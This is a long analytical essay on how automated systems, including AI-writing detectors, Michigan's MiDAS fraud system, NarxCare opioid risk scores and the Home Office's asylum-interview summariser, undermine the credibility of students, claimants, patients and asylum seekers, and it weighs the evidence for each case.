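When an AI-writing detector flags a student's essay as the work of a chatbot, it gives the teacher a score. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) points out that the detector provides no evidence anyone could check. A plagiarism checker, by contrast, can show the teacher the copied source. In a 2024 survey the paper mentions, two-thirds of American teachers used AI-writing detectors regularly.

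Many detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, and treat predictable text as more likely to be machine-written. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which also make their writing predictable.

Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors in 2023, with results reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The detectors labelled more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native writers as AI-generated, but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. They flagged far fewer of the non-native essays after ChatGPT had enriched the vocabulary, so students who wrote their own essays could avoid a false accusation by having ChatGPT revise them.

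The comparison has a weakness, since essays for an English test differ from American school essays in more than the writer's first language. Turnitin replied that its detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. That is a company's finding about its own product, but an outside tester could check whether the gap depends on length.

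Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided the problem of comparing different writers by running 13 open detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents, mostly academic. Each pair contained a non-native speaker's text and the same text corrected by a professional editor. To measure false positives, they used documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT was available.

| Detector | Originals flagged as AI | Edited versions flagged as AI |
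|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93% | 94% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25% | 32% |
| LastDE+ | 20% | 27% |
| MAGE | 17% | 8% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing lowered MAGE's false-positive rate but raised those of Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+. If detectors simply penalised non-native English, it should have lowered them all. The study therefore complicates Liang's explanation, but it doesn't refute the gap he found, because it included no native writers for comparison. It also used one fixed cut-off for all the detectors and tested no commercial ones, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the documents. At that cut-off, Log-rank flagged every human text, so a flag from it is no evidence that a text is machine-written, because it can't flag machine-written texts at a higher rate. A maker who tuned the cut-off could bring the false-positive rate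 well below 100%.

Groups other than second-language writers may also be at risk. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes research in which detectors wrongly flagged many literature reviews, presumably because such reviews are formal and formulaic. Some autistic people believe that detectors and teachers mistake their style for a machine's. To test this, Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

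The difference is statistically significant but small. If 2% of texts are machine-written and a detector catches 90% of them, a flag is right 55% of the time when the false-flag rate is 1.5%, and 49% of the time when it is 1.9%. Chambers and Kelley had to infer who was autistic from where people posted, and some of the posts may really have been machine-written. The detector also dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about the detectors schools use now.

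Much less is known about what happens after a student denies the charge. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment, and Black teenagers said so twice as often as white and Latino ones. These figures rely on the students' own accounts and don't separate accusations based on software from those based on a teacher's hunch, so prejudice among teachers could explain the racial gap at least as well as bias in detectors. These detector studies don't follow any student into a hearing, so they can't show whose denials succeed.

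A student can support a denial with notes or a document history that shows the essay being written over several evenings. But a student who wrote it in one sitting on a library computer may have neither. A teacher can instead ask the student to explain the argument, although that disadvantages students who are nervous or whose spoken English is weaker.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to decide fraud cases without human backup. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in that period, and a state review of some of them found that 93% of the findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). GovTech reports that the agency acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people.

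Many of these flags came from a disagreement between a claimant and an employer. A critic of the system told Michigan Public (2015) that people applying for benefits answered standard questions by choosing from fixed answers, with no real place to explain their situation. The agency then sent the employer a questionnaire, the critic said, and if the answers differed, MiDAS treated any fraud as the claimant's. Employers had an interest in contesting claims because a tax on them largely paid for the benefits. The system therefore accepted the employer's account over the claimant's before the claimant had a chance to deny anything.

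According to the agency's later account (Michigan UIA, 2023), when the program received conflicting information on an important fact, it allowed the agency to stop payments and open a case to establish overpayments and, where applicable, fraud penalties. The program also sent a fact-finding questionnaire, which was the claimant's opportunity to deny the accusation.

Many people never got to deny the accusation. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state's Auditor General found the agency had failed to notify many of the accused, who had 30 days under state law to contest a finding. If they didn't, the state could take up to four times the amount of the alleged fraud from their wages or tax refunds. Theresa Martin told Northern Express (*Unemployed and Under Attack*, 2016) that she learned of the accusation from a bill for almost $9,000.

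Silence is weaker evidence of guilt when letters get lost. In the worked example, 5% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent didn't deny the accusation. Someone who receives the letter and says nothing has a 65% probability of being guilty, so the agency would have some reason to be suspicious. But if 40% of the letters never arrive, most of the silent people are people who never got one, and the probability falls to 28%, barely above what it was before the letters were sent. An agency that can't tell whether its letters arrive should treat the lack of a reply as almost no evidence of guilt.

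The Auditor General found that only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, as on the platforms, but the state's review found a 93% error rate, so that can't explain much of the result. For the cases in that review, an official who ignored MiDAS and believed every denial would have been right far more often than the system was. The agency was also reviewing some 28,000 findings in which staff were involved, and GovTech describes their error rate as lower but still significant. Years later Dale (2023), the agency's director, cited the 93% figure in a letter to the Auditor General and said that work to replace the system had begun the year before.

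These error figures don't separate claimants by race or language, so they can't show whether MiDAS wrongly accused some groups more often than others. Its rule favoured employers over claimants, regardless of who the claimants were. Fitting it to Fricker's central case would require evidence that the people who wrote the rule distrusted the unemployed as a group. The wider accounts require less, since the agency could have asked both sides for proof before deciding that one was lying. *Epistemic Injustice and Government Information Systems* (Hulstijn, Dong and Markovich, 2024) applies the broader idea of epistemic injustice to two similar scandals, over Dutch childcare benefits and Australian welfare debts.

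### First-hand claims that no published source records

An accused person's reply is often a claim about their own experience, such as having posted a form on a certain day. Researchers have mostly designed automated fact-checking for public claims rather than for replies like this. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) describes the usual process, in which software picks out claims that need checking, searches for evidence, and judges whether the evidence supports or refutes each claim. The survey classes claims based on personal experience as uncheckable, so the software would normally discard them at the first step.

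Researchers give different reasons for this. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) says that a claim about personal experience is not an assertion about the world. That can't be right in general, because "I posted the form on Tuesday" is either true or false. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a set of test cases for automatic fact-checkers, is more careful. It treats such claims as objective facts that are not widely known, and lets labelers leave the list of evidence empty.

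Human fact-checkers keep investigating when a search finds nothing. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) examined how the American site PolitiFact handles claims that no published evidence contradicts. PolitiFact's staff often look for the claimant's own source and check whether it supports the claim. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) adds that fact-checkers may interview experts and track down several sources, and describes this work as beyond the software of the time. Today's AI agents can do some of it, but a checker that only searches published text still can't question witnesses, such as the clerk who took a person's form.

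Setting a first-hand claim aside is reasonable if readers of the result understand that nobody has assessed it. The labels make this harder to tell. Datasets often merge verdicts such as "unproven", "undetermined" and "mixture" into "not enough information", according to *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what fact-checkers need from automated fact-checking tools. A claim that someone investigated without success then gets the same label as one with evidence on both sides.

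The less completely events are reported, the less a missing report counts against someone who says one happened. If newspapers report 3% of evictions in a town, 97% of tenants who truthfully say they were evicted will have no article to support them, so the missing article is almost no evidence against them. If newspapers reported 60%, a missing article would be a fair reason for doubt. A checker that treated the two cases alike would create a credibility deficit for people whose lives get little coverage.

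There is very little evidence on whether automated checkers answer "refuted" instead of "not enough information" more often for some groups than for others. The 2021 survey warns that claims from marginalised groups may receive extra scrutiny, but it bases this on a study of human journalists, who trusted stories from male sources more and saw less need to verify them. According to the survey, datasets built from journalists' choices could pass this habit on to automated checkers. No published audit appears to have given a fact-checking system the same first-hand claim from different speakers and compared how often it gives each answer.

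## What happens to a patient's word when a score or a record disagrees?

A patient who says she is in pain is making a first-hand claim that no published source can confirm. Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, argue that chronically ill people are especially vulnerable to unfair disbelief. Doctors and others may assume that these patients are muddled by illness, too afraid to think straight, or exaggerating. If a patient then gives a clear account, listeners may decide that she is just having a good day. Short appointments, shift work and standard protocols leave doctors little time to find out otherwise. In a 1984 study that Kidd and Carel cite, doctors first interrupted after 18 seconds on average, and patients finished their opening statement in only 17 of 74 visits. Kidd and Carel accept that some illnesses, such as dementia and psychosis, make people less reliable,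 but they object to doctors judging a patient's credibility by a stereotype of the ill.

### Doubt in the medical record

Doctors also record their doubts in notes that other doctors can read. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, analysed 13,065,081 notes that 12,027 clinicians wrote about 1,537,587 patients. The notes date from 2016 to 2023 and come from a health system with five hospitals in the mid-Atlantic United States.

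The researchers looked for language that undermines a patient's sincerity or competence. Words such as "claims", "insists", "adamant", "drug-seeking" and "malingering" can suggest that a patient is lying. "Poor historian" is medical shorthand for someone who gives an unreliable account of their own illness. A word search alone would make mistakes, because "insists he has stopped drinking" implies doubt, while "insists on seeing a cardiologist" describes a demand. At least two people labelled each of 2,337 excerpts containing these terms, as part of a larger set, and the researchers trained a language model on the labels. The model classified 92% of excerpts correctly.

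| Patients | Notes undermining credibility | Odds of any doubt | Odds of doubting sincerity | Odds of doubting competence | Odds of praise, such as "good historian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.7% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 1.1% | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.6% | 0.99* | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.95* |
| Asian | 0.4% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.95* | 1.30 |

The percentages come from the study's raw counts. The odds are relative to white patients, and an asterisk marks a difference that chance could explain. The odds are adjusted for age, gender, insurance, use of an interpreter, addiction, severe mental illness, the hospital department and the clinician's role. Without these adjustments, the odds of doubt for Black patients were 1.55 times those for white patients. Some of the adjustments may hide part of the gap, since a diagnosis of addiction can depend on whether a doctor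 believed the patient.

Notes expressing doubt about a patient's word are rare, but they stay in the patient's file. There were about 11 such notes for every 100 Black patients and 6 for every 100 white patients, though some patients had several.

"Drug-seeking" and similar terms were the exception. Clinicians used them less often about Black patients than about other patients. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid the phrase because they know the stereotype. If so, clinicians may have changed their wording but not how much they believe the patient.

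Nobody checked whether the patients' accounts were accurate, so the study measures expressed doubt but not how much of it was warranted. "Poor historian" may also describe a doctor who took a poor history. Beach and colleagues call the racial gap testimonial injustice and suggest implicit bias as the cause, but the notes alone can't rule out other causes, such as worse communication between doctors and Black patients. On the other hand, the short list of terms left out subtler signs of doubt, such as quotation marks around a patient's words, which earlier research had found more often in Black patients' notes.

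### Could a model learn the doubt?

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its old notes to predict which patients doctors treated with strong painkillers. If doctors gave less to patients whose notes said "insists", the model will learn that the word predicts less treatment. It will recommend less for new patients whose files contain the word, and Black patients' files are more likely to contain it. This can happen even if the model isn't given anyone's race. A tool that summarises records could pass on a doctor's doubt more directly, by copying "poor historian" into the paragraph the next doctor reads first.

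Evidence supports parts of this path. Beach and colleagues cite research in which stigmatising language in a note affected the attitudes and decisions of clinicians who read it. Their own classifier shows that software can detect doubt about a patient in a note. But they didn't test whether a model built for another purpose would give that patient's words less weight, so that step is an inference from their study.

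A model can learn unequal treatment from other kinds of record. *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (Pozzi, 2024) discusses a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. They examined an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The algorithm used past medical costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had lower costs because they had less access to care, so it rated them as less sick than they were. But it learned this from spending, not from anything doctors wrote about credibility. To test directly whether doctors' wording affects a model, researchers could give it two copies of a file, one in which the patient "reports" severe pain and one in which she "insists" on it, and compare the treatment it recommends.

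### Pozzi's argument about opioid scores

In July 2020 a hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while she was still unwell, telling her she probably didn't know how high some of the risk scores in her chart were. The scores came from NarxCare, a commercial product that summarises a patient's history of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. Pharmacies turned her away too. Kathryn had never misused drugs, according to Pozzi, but saying so made no difference.

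Pozzi begins with the signs that hearers use to decide whom to trust, such as being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England, one of Fricker's examples. A doctor who can see a broken bone on an X-ray hardly needs such signs. With chronic pain, though, the patient's account may be the only evidence, so the decision to prescribe depends on whether the doctor trusts the patient. A risk score looks like an objective measure of whether the patient can be trusted. If it is high, the doctor may take the report of pain as an attempt to get drugs.

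Pozzi cites a study in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying prescription records unless the condition was acute and verifiable. That fits her argument well, because the exception covers the patients whose word the clinicians least needed to rely on. But the finding, as she quotes it, concerns prescription records in general and doesn't isolate the effect of a score.

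In a blog post, *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?*, Pozzi gives three reasons why a score should not determine a patient's credibility:

- Automation bias may lead doctors to give the score more credit than the evidence supports.
- The score relies on correlations across a population, and some are spurious. They can misclassify individuals, particularly those from disadvantaged groups.
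- The harm spreads widely and is hard for doctors to notice and correct. A colleague can overrule one prejudiced doctor, but many doctors and pharmacists see the same score.

Doctors also use correlations when they reason from what is usual among similar patients. Pozzi objects more narrowly to drawing conclusions about an individual from population data without considering that person's situation. She also accepts that a doctor can have good reasons to disbelieve a patient.

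### The commentaries and Pozzi's reply

Burns replies in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains* that almost the same criticisms apply to human judgement. Nobody can inspect the biases a doctor had on a particular day last year, but a well-designed system could apply the same rules to everyone and let outsiders examine them. Burns calls a system rigorous if people can question it at least as fully and accurately as they could reasonably expect to question a person doing the same job. He concedes that current opioid scores may not meet that standard.

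Burns is therefore defending a system that could exist, while Pozzi is criticising one that doctors already use. Greater transparency would answer some of Pozzi's objections. But even a perfectly transparent score of a patient's exposure to opioids wouldn't measure whether the patient is in pain, so a doctor would be wrong to use it to judge that.

George Gillett, writing about psychiatry, objected that Pozzi idealises ordinary medical practice. In her reply, reprinted as an appendix to her thesis, Pozzi agrees that doctors commit testimonial injustice without any software. But she thinks that when a score is involved, the harm spreads further and doctors have little independent information that would justify siding with the patient against the score. She says she has no general objection to machine learning in medicine.

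Another commentator, Nguyen, argued that automation bias is the core of the problem. Pozzi replies that even a sceptical doctor would find it very hard to depart from a score, because the law requires physicians to "observe" the recommendations. Her original paper describes a weaker duty. It says that some states require clinicians to consult prescription records, which a doctor can do and still believe the patient. But the paper also notes that doctors labelled as overprescribers can face legal action, which leads them to rely too heavily on the scores.

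Other clinicians report the same pressure. *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support* (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023) describes a climate of fear in which federal drug agents monitor prescription databases and many clinicians have abruptly cut or stopped opioid prescriptions. Doctors who don't trust the score at all may still follow it to protect themselves. Pozzi's answer to Nguyen still holds if it is based on the threat of legal action instead of a duty to follow the score.

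Pozzi acknowledges that she doesn't offer a solution. Ferlito and De Proost (2023) address this gap in *Ubuntu as a complementary perspective for addressing epistemic (in)justice*. They draw on Ubuntu, a southern African concept that emphasises people's connections with one another, to argue for community involvement and forward-looking responsibility.

### How NarxCare calculates its scores

Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual v2.0* (2024) sets out the method. The software uses state databases of controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed, and gives each patient separate scores from 000 to 999 for opioids, sedatives and stimulants. For the opioid score, it looks at the number of prescribers and pharmacies, the doses, and the days on which prescriptions from different prescribers overlapped. It does this for the last two months, six months, year and two years, converts the results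 to percentiles among the state's patients, and takes a weighted average. In the manual's example:

(77 × 1 + 61 × 1 + 84 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 57 × 2) / 8 = 63

The five terms stand for prescribers, pharmacies, opioid dose, sedative dose and overlaps. The last digit of the score is the number of active prescriptions. This patient has two, so the score is 632. In the state that Bamboo Health used as an example, about 1% of patients scored 600 or more.

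Critics have worried that the method penalises patients at group practices, and the manual's sample tables allow a rough check. Suppose a patient has had a monthly opioid prescription for six months and collects each one a day early. If six doctors at her clinic take turns writing the prescriptions, she will score about 50 points higher than if one doctor had written them all, even though her drugs and doses are the same. The score rises because she has more prescribers and the early collections now count as overlaps. That increase wouldn't turn a low score into a high one by itself, but seeing several specialists and using several pharmacies would raise the score further.

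NarxCare also produces a separate overdose score from ten inputs. Past treatment for opioid addiction carries about 30% of the weight, and being male about 16%. A man can therefore score higher than a woman with an identical prescription history. Neither score accounts for the patient's diagnosis or how much pain they are in.

Pozzi treats criminal history and past trauma as inputs to these scores, but the manual lists only data from the prescription databases, including age and gender. Buonora and colleagues report that several states add criminal justice records to their databases, and that state manuals as recent as 2020 said NarxCare could take in outside data. Pozzi's point about over-policed groups may have applied to some versions, but the 2024 formula doesn't support it.

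### What the validation studies found

Bamboo Health developed the overdose score by comparing over 5,000 people who had died of an unintentional overdose with about 500,000 other patients in one Midwestern state. The odds of having died were 182 times as high for people scoring 500 to 599 as for those scoring under 200. In a second state, the odds were only 4.8 times as high for people scoring 500 or more and 3.8 times as high for those scoring 200 to 299, so a very high score there meant little more than a fairly low one. Bamboo Health cautions that the second sample was small, with about 400 deaths and few high scores.

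The manual also gives the score a precision of 73%, which normally means that 73% of the patients it flags had the outcome. That figure fits a sample in which half the patients had died, but not the second sample as a whole. At the manual's error rates, the score would flag about 300 of the 400 people in that sample who had died and 8,600 of the 32,000 who hadn't, so only about 3% of flagged patients would be people who had died. The share would be even lower in ordinary practice, where overdose deaths are much rarer. Bamboo Health warns that the score doesn't predict whether a patient will die of an overdose, and that clinicians should not use any of this information as their sole reason for giving or refusing a drug.

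Outside researchers tested the opioid score on 1,523 people collecting opioid prescriptions at 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana, according to a press release carried by TMCnet (2021). They compared it with a World Health Organization substance use questionnaire. Buonora and colleagues report a false positive rate of 17%, a false negative rate of 13% and a kappa of 0.35. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. People with more severe pain were among the most likely to get a falsely high score, as were those who were widowed, retired, disabled or on leave from work.

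Bamboo Health (2021) presented the study as evidence that NarxCare works as an initial screener. A screener only identifies people for follow-up questions, so using NarxCare this way doesn't require doctors to disbelieve anyone. Buonora and colleagues object that the study measured self-reported drug use rather than overdoses or other clinical events.

The researchers judged the score by how well it matched what people said about their own drug use. Its best outside validation therefore depends on treating patients' testimony as true, which is awkward for anyone who uses the score to overrule patients. People may well answer more honestly in a study than when they need a prescription. But if patients' answers are too unreliable to believe, the study can't show that the score is accurate.

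*External Validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026) tested a competing score, built into the widely used Epic records software, on data from a much larger group of 704,764 primary care patients. The score was good at ranking patients by risk, but only about 7% of those with high scores had the event it was meant to predict, and most patients who had the event did not have high scores. A doctor who treated every high score as proof of addiction would be wrong about the great majority of high-scoring patients.

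Patients have little opportunity to contest a NarxCare score. According to the Medscape article *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025), in 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration declined a petition to recall the software, and in 2025 a pain patients' group asked the agency to review whether it needs to be regulated as a medical device. The company maintains that the law exempts NarxCare because the software makes no clinical recommendations and only helps clinicians decide, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023).

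### Under-triage and disbelief

Opioid scores don't use what patients say, but language models that rank emergency patients by urgency usually do. A model may under-triage a patient, which means ranking them as less urgent than their condition warrants, and treating the patient's account as unreliable is only one possible cause. Young and Matthews's audit of emergency cases found that DeepSeek-V3.1 tended to rate women as less urgent than men with identical records, but it did not establish whether the model treated the women's symptoms as less credible.

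Suppose a woman with a history of panic attacks reports crushing chest pain, and a model gives her a low priority. The model might have discounted her description as exaggerated, which would be a credibility deficit if the description is accurate. It might instead have taken the severity of her pain as reported but attributed the pain to panic. Or it might have taken her full account as reported and ranked her low because heart attacks are statistically rare in women her age. She waits just as long in each case, but the model discounted what she said only in the first.

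Pozzi's contrast between a visible fracture and chronic pain suggests a way to test whether a model discounts a patient's word. An auditor could write one case in which the patient reports a high fever at home and another in which a nurse has just measured it, then add a psychiatric history to each. Suppose the history lowers the urgency rating by 0.6 of a level when the patient reports the fever, but by only 0.1 when the nurse measures it. The extra 0.5 would be evidence that the model gives the patient's word less weight because of her history. If the rating fell by 0.6 in both cases, the model would be reacting to the history in some other way.

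## What happens to an asylum seeker's account when software processes it?

Asylum seekers, like patients in chronic pain, often have little evidence beyond their own account. Vallorani notes in *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* (2026) that people lose their identity documents on the journey or have them confiscated, and that some never had any. Officials then ask about things like the applicant's village, local customs and political institutions, and compare the answers with what they know about the country.

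### Consistency, detail and plausibility

In the UK, an official first decides whether the applicant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that could lead to persecution, and whether they do fear it. If so, the official then decides whether persecution is reasonably likely if they return, which is an easier test to meet. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which the British digital rights group commissioned from lawyers, describes both steps. A woman who can't convince the official that she converted to Christianity fails at the first step, even if her country is very dangerous for converts.

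Officials generally look for an account that is consistent, detailed and plausible. An honest applicant can fall short on any of these.

Applicants tell their story at least twice, at a screening interview and again at a longer one. Their memories may change between interviews, as an eyewitness's can, and trauma may leave someone with vivid fragments but no clear order of events. An interpreter can also create a contradiction by translating the same word as "cousin" in one interview and "brother" in the next. If applicants date events by harvests or festivals, the dates may shift when somebody converts them to calendar dates.

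Asylum seekers give less detail when they avoid thinking about what happened or are too ashamed to describe a rape to a stranger. An interpreter who condenses a long answer removes more detail. Applicants may also not know which details a foreign official expects to hear.

Whether an account seems plausible depends partly on how the official thinks people behave. An official may doubt that a man went back for his mother's funeral to a city where the police wanted him, though in his community a son who missed it would be disgraced. Trauma can make a person act in ways that look irrational afterwards, and an idiom translated word for word can make a sensible answer sound absurd.

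The three signs are weak, and probably weakest for the people who have suffered the most, but they have some use. In the lie-detection experiments, the prompts that told models to look for detail did slightly better than the rest.

Some safeguards depend on somebody noticing the problem. Germany's asylum office, the BAMF, told Tünews international (*Translation during interviews*, 2026) that it uses an interpreter for the applicant's dialect if it knows which one they speak, and that the official may bring in another interpreter if difficulties arise. But an official who doesn't speak the applicant's language may not notice the difficulties.

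Applicants may also have too little time to give their account. The UK's borders inspector examined asylum decisions in the second half of 2025, when the target for an interview was two hours. In a survey for *An inspection of asylum casework*, 77% of officials disagreed that this was long enough. The Home Office replied that since November 2024 it had allowed up to three hours where necessary. The inspector's staff also found case files in which officials had asked applicants to limit their answers and had not properly explored important facts. A different official may decide the claim, so an applicant who kept answers brief as instructed may seem vague to someone who reads the transcript later.

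### A summary of the interview

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, extended its Asylum Case Summarisation tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. The tool uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published that October after a six-month investigation, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool shapes the record on which an official judges credibility, although it doesn't score credibility itself and, unlike iBorderCtrl, isn't meant to detect lies.

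Johari (2026) argues that a language model reconstructs testimony because it writes new text, whereas a search tool would show passages from the official transcript. The lawyers write that the model may invent a fact, overlook something in the middle of a long text, or misjudge what is relevant. They also cite research in which language models struggled with the subtext of stories. Suppose an applicant says that soldiers took her sister away, and an hour later that her sister "came home different" and never married. A human reader would probably understand what she is avoiding, but a model's summary might report only that soldiers detained the sister and released her.

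Errors can also favour the applicant. A model that writes smooth prose may make a muddled account orderly and so give a false story more credibility than it deserves.

#### The pilot

The Home Office tested the tool in two eight-week pilots in 2024. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials who had summaries spent on average 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing a transcript than a comparison group. Technical specialists read every summary before officials could use it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the users who had summaries, 23% said they weren't fully confident in them. That figure seems to come from a survey that only 26 people answered, in which case it represents six of them.

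The Home Office also sampled decisions from both groups and found that a similar proportion of each passed quality review. It concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed their quality. This is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the specialists had already removed the summaries they judged to be bad. The lawyers also object that the Home Office didn't measure whether the summaries contained the facts that mattered.

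#### The checks since April 2026

Home Office specialists checked 203 AI summaries of asylum interviews between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. Open Rights Group's full report puts the failure rate at 22%, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Specialists then reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed. Open Rights Group therefore counts 15% of the 203 summaries as unfit for use after the second review.

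Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked just 0.3% of summaries. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the estimate uses the roughly 70,000 cases it would have handled in four months at its average rate. Checking a small fraction can be enough to estimate an error rate. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the true rate of failure at first review was probably between 17% and 28%. But if there really were 70,000 summaries, between 10,000 and 16,000 were faulty, and almost all of those would have gone to officials unchecked.

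Open Rights Group says that errors are more common than in the pilot, which may be true, but the two rates measure different things. Illingworth found that a summary now fails if specialists judge it unhelpful for getting to know a case or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. They also score its relevance, which covers whether it omits the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail it. In the pilot, summaries could be removed for missing information. The newer checks may therefore undercount omissions, though a badly incomplete summary might still fail as unhelpful.

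#### The Home Office's case for the tool

In April 2026, Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, defended the tool in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). He said officials can't use it to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding. Quality checks also cover whether officials considered every document.

There is a reasonable argument for such a tool. People forget and misread long transcripts too, and an official who returns to a case weeks after the interview may benefit from a reminder. In the pilot survey, 77% of respondents said the summary helped them understand a case quickly. Delay also hurts applicants, and 62,171 cases were waiting for a first decision in September 2025.

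Illingworth and the lawyers both ask how the tool can save time if officials still read everything. The 23-minute saving was in time spent on transcripts, so Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That doesn't quite follow, because people can read faster once they know the outline of a story, and a 32% saving implies that officials with summaries still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript. But the pilot measured only how long they spent, so it can't show whether they skipped pages.

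It is also unclear whether decisions have become faster, as promised. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer first decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. Causes other than the tool, such as staff turnover, could explain this. The inspector had found that 42% of officials were leaving the job each year.

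#### What the applicant can correct

Applicants or their lawyers receive the transcript and recording of the interview, so they can point out mistakes. They don't see the summary, and Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell them about the use of AI. If an official refuses a claim because of a contradiction that the summary introduced, the applicant may learn from the refusal letter that her dates conflict, but not that AI caused this. Officials would also find the contradiction hard to trace, because the designers of the pilot version left out references to the transcript to keep the tool simple.

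The lawyers warn that officials might base refusals on errors of fact, and they conclude, according to Open Rights Group, that the Home Office's approach is probably unlawful. They were writing for a group that campaigns against the tools, and no court had ruled on the point. In June 2026 the UK's information regulator allowed the Home Office to withhold further details of its pilot evaluation (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The borders inspector has since asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

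#### Do the summaries fail some groups more often?

The software could plausibly put some groups at a disadvantage, but the published figures don't measure whether it does. A model may be less accurate with the literal phrasing of interpreted speech, or with customs that English-language texts seldom describe. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) raises the question of how the pilot's errors were distributed by nationality and language. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but said the pilot was too small to test every characteristic.

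The 203 later checks are also too few. If 20 of them involved speakers of one language, we would expect four or five failures at the overall rate, and seven could easily occur by chance. A matched audit would need fewer cases. Researchers could write two versions of one interview, one fluent and one phrased as an interpreter might render it, and count how many of the applicant's material points appear in each summary.

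#### Country information and chatbots

The Home Office's second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers officials' questions about conditions in the applicant's country. It can change how plausible the applicant's account seems, even though it never processes the account. If its answer omits that militias in one province recruit children, an applicant who fled such a militia may appear to be making it up. In the pilot, 5% of surveyed users said they weren't confident in the tool's accuracy. By August 2026 the Home Office had stopped testing the tool.

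The inspector also found that some staff had inappropriately used general chatbots, including ChatGPT, in interviews and decision letters. If an official asked one whether an applicant was telling the truth, its answer would deserve very little weight. In Markowitz and Levine's tests, an honest speaker's chance of being judged truthful depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

### An accent as evidence of origin

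Germany's BAMF uses software to help test where applicants come from. The applicant describes a picture in their native language over a special telephone. The software compares the recording with stored voice samples and gives the likely countries of origin as percentages, according to Vallorani. FragDenStaat's freedom of information request, *BAMF's use of Language and Dialect Identification Assistance System (DIAS)*, lists four varieties of Arabic that the software covered: Egyptian, Iraqi, Levantine and Gulf.

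The software's result does not depend on what the applicant says about the picture. In Gray's terms, the applicant is a source of information here, not an informant. The result can still conflict with the applicant's testimony, such as the statement "I grew up in Aleppo".

Even a correctly recognised accent is limited evidence of nationality. People in Syria, Lebanon and Jordan all speak Levantine Arabic, so the software could miss a Lebanese applicant's false claim to be Syrian. A Syrian who spent her childhood in Cairo may sound Egyptian. Vallorani adds that linguists know little about speech in some regions, and that speech can change quickly in places such as Afghanistan. The BAMF bought its Levantine voice samples from the University of Pennsylvania but hasn't disclosed where the others came from.

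German authorities acknowledge a 15% margin of error. Suppose that 1,000 applicants say they are Syrian and 900 of them are. If the software is wrong about 15% of each group, it contradicts 135 honest applicants and 85 dishonest ones, so 61% of the people it contradicts are telling the truth. If it were instead wrong about 40% of the honest applicants, as it might be with a dialect that the stored samples barely cover, that share would be 81%.

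This calculation overstates how well the software works, because the software would catch fewer false claims from people whose real country shares the dialect. The 40% figure is invented, and a single overall error rate doesn't show which speakers the software misjudges. A credibility deficit for speakers of poorly covered dialects is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown.

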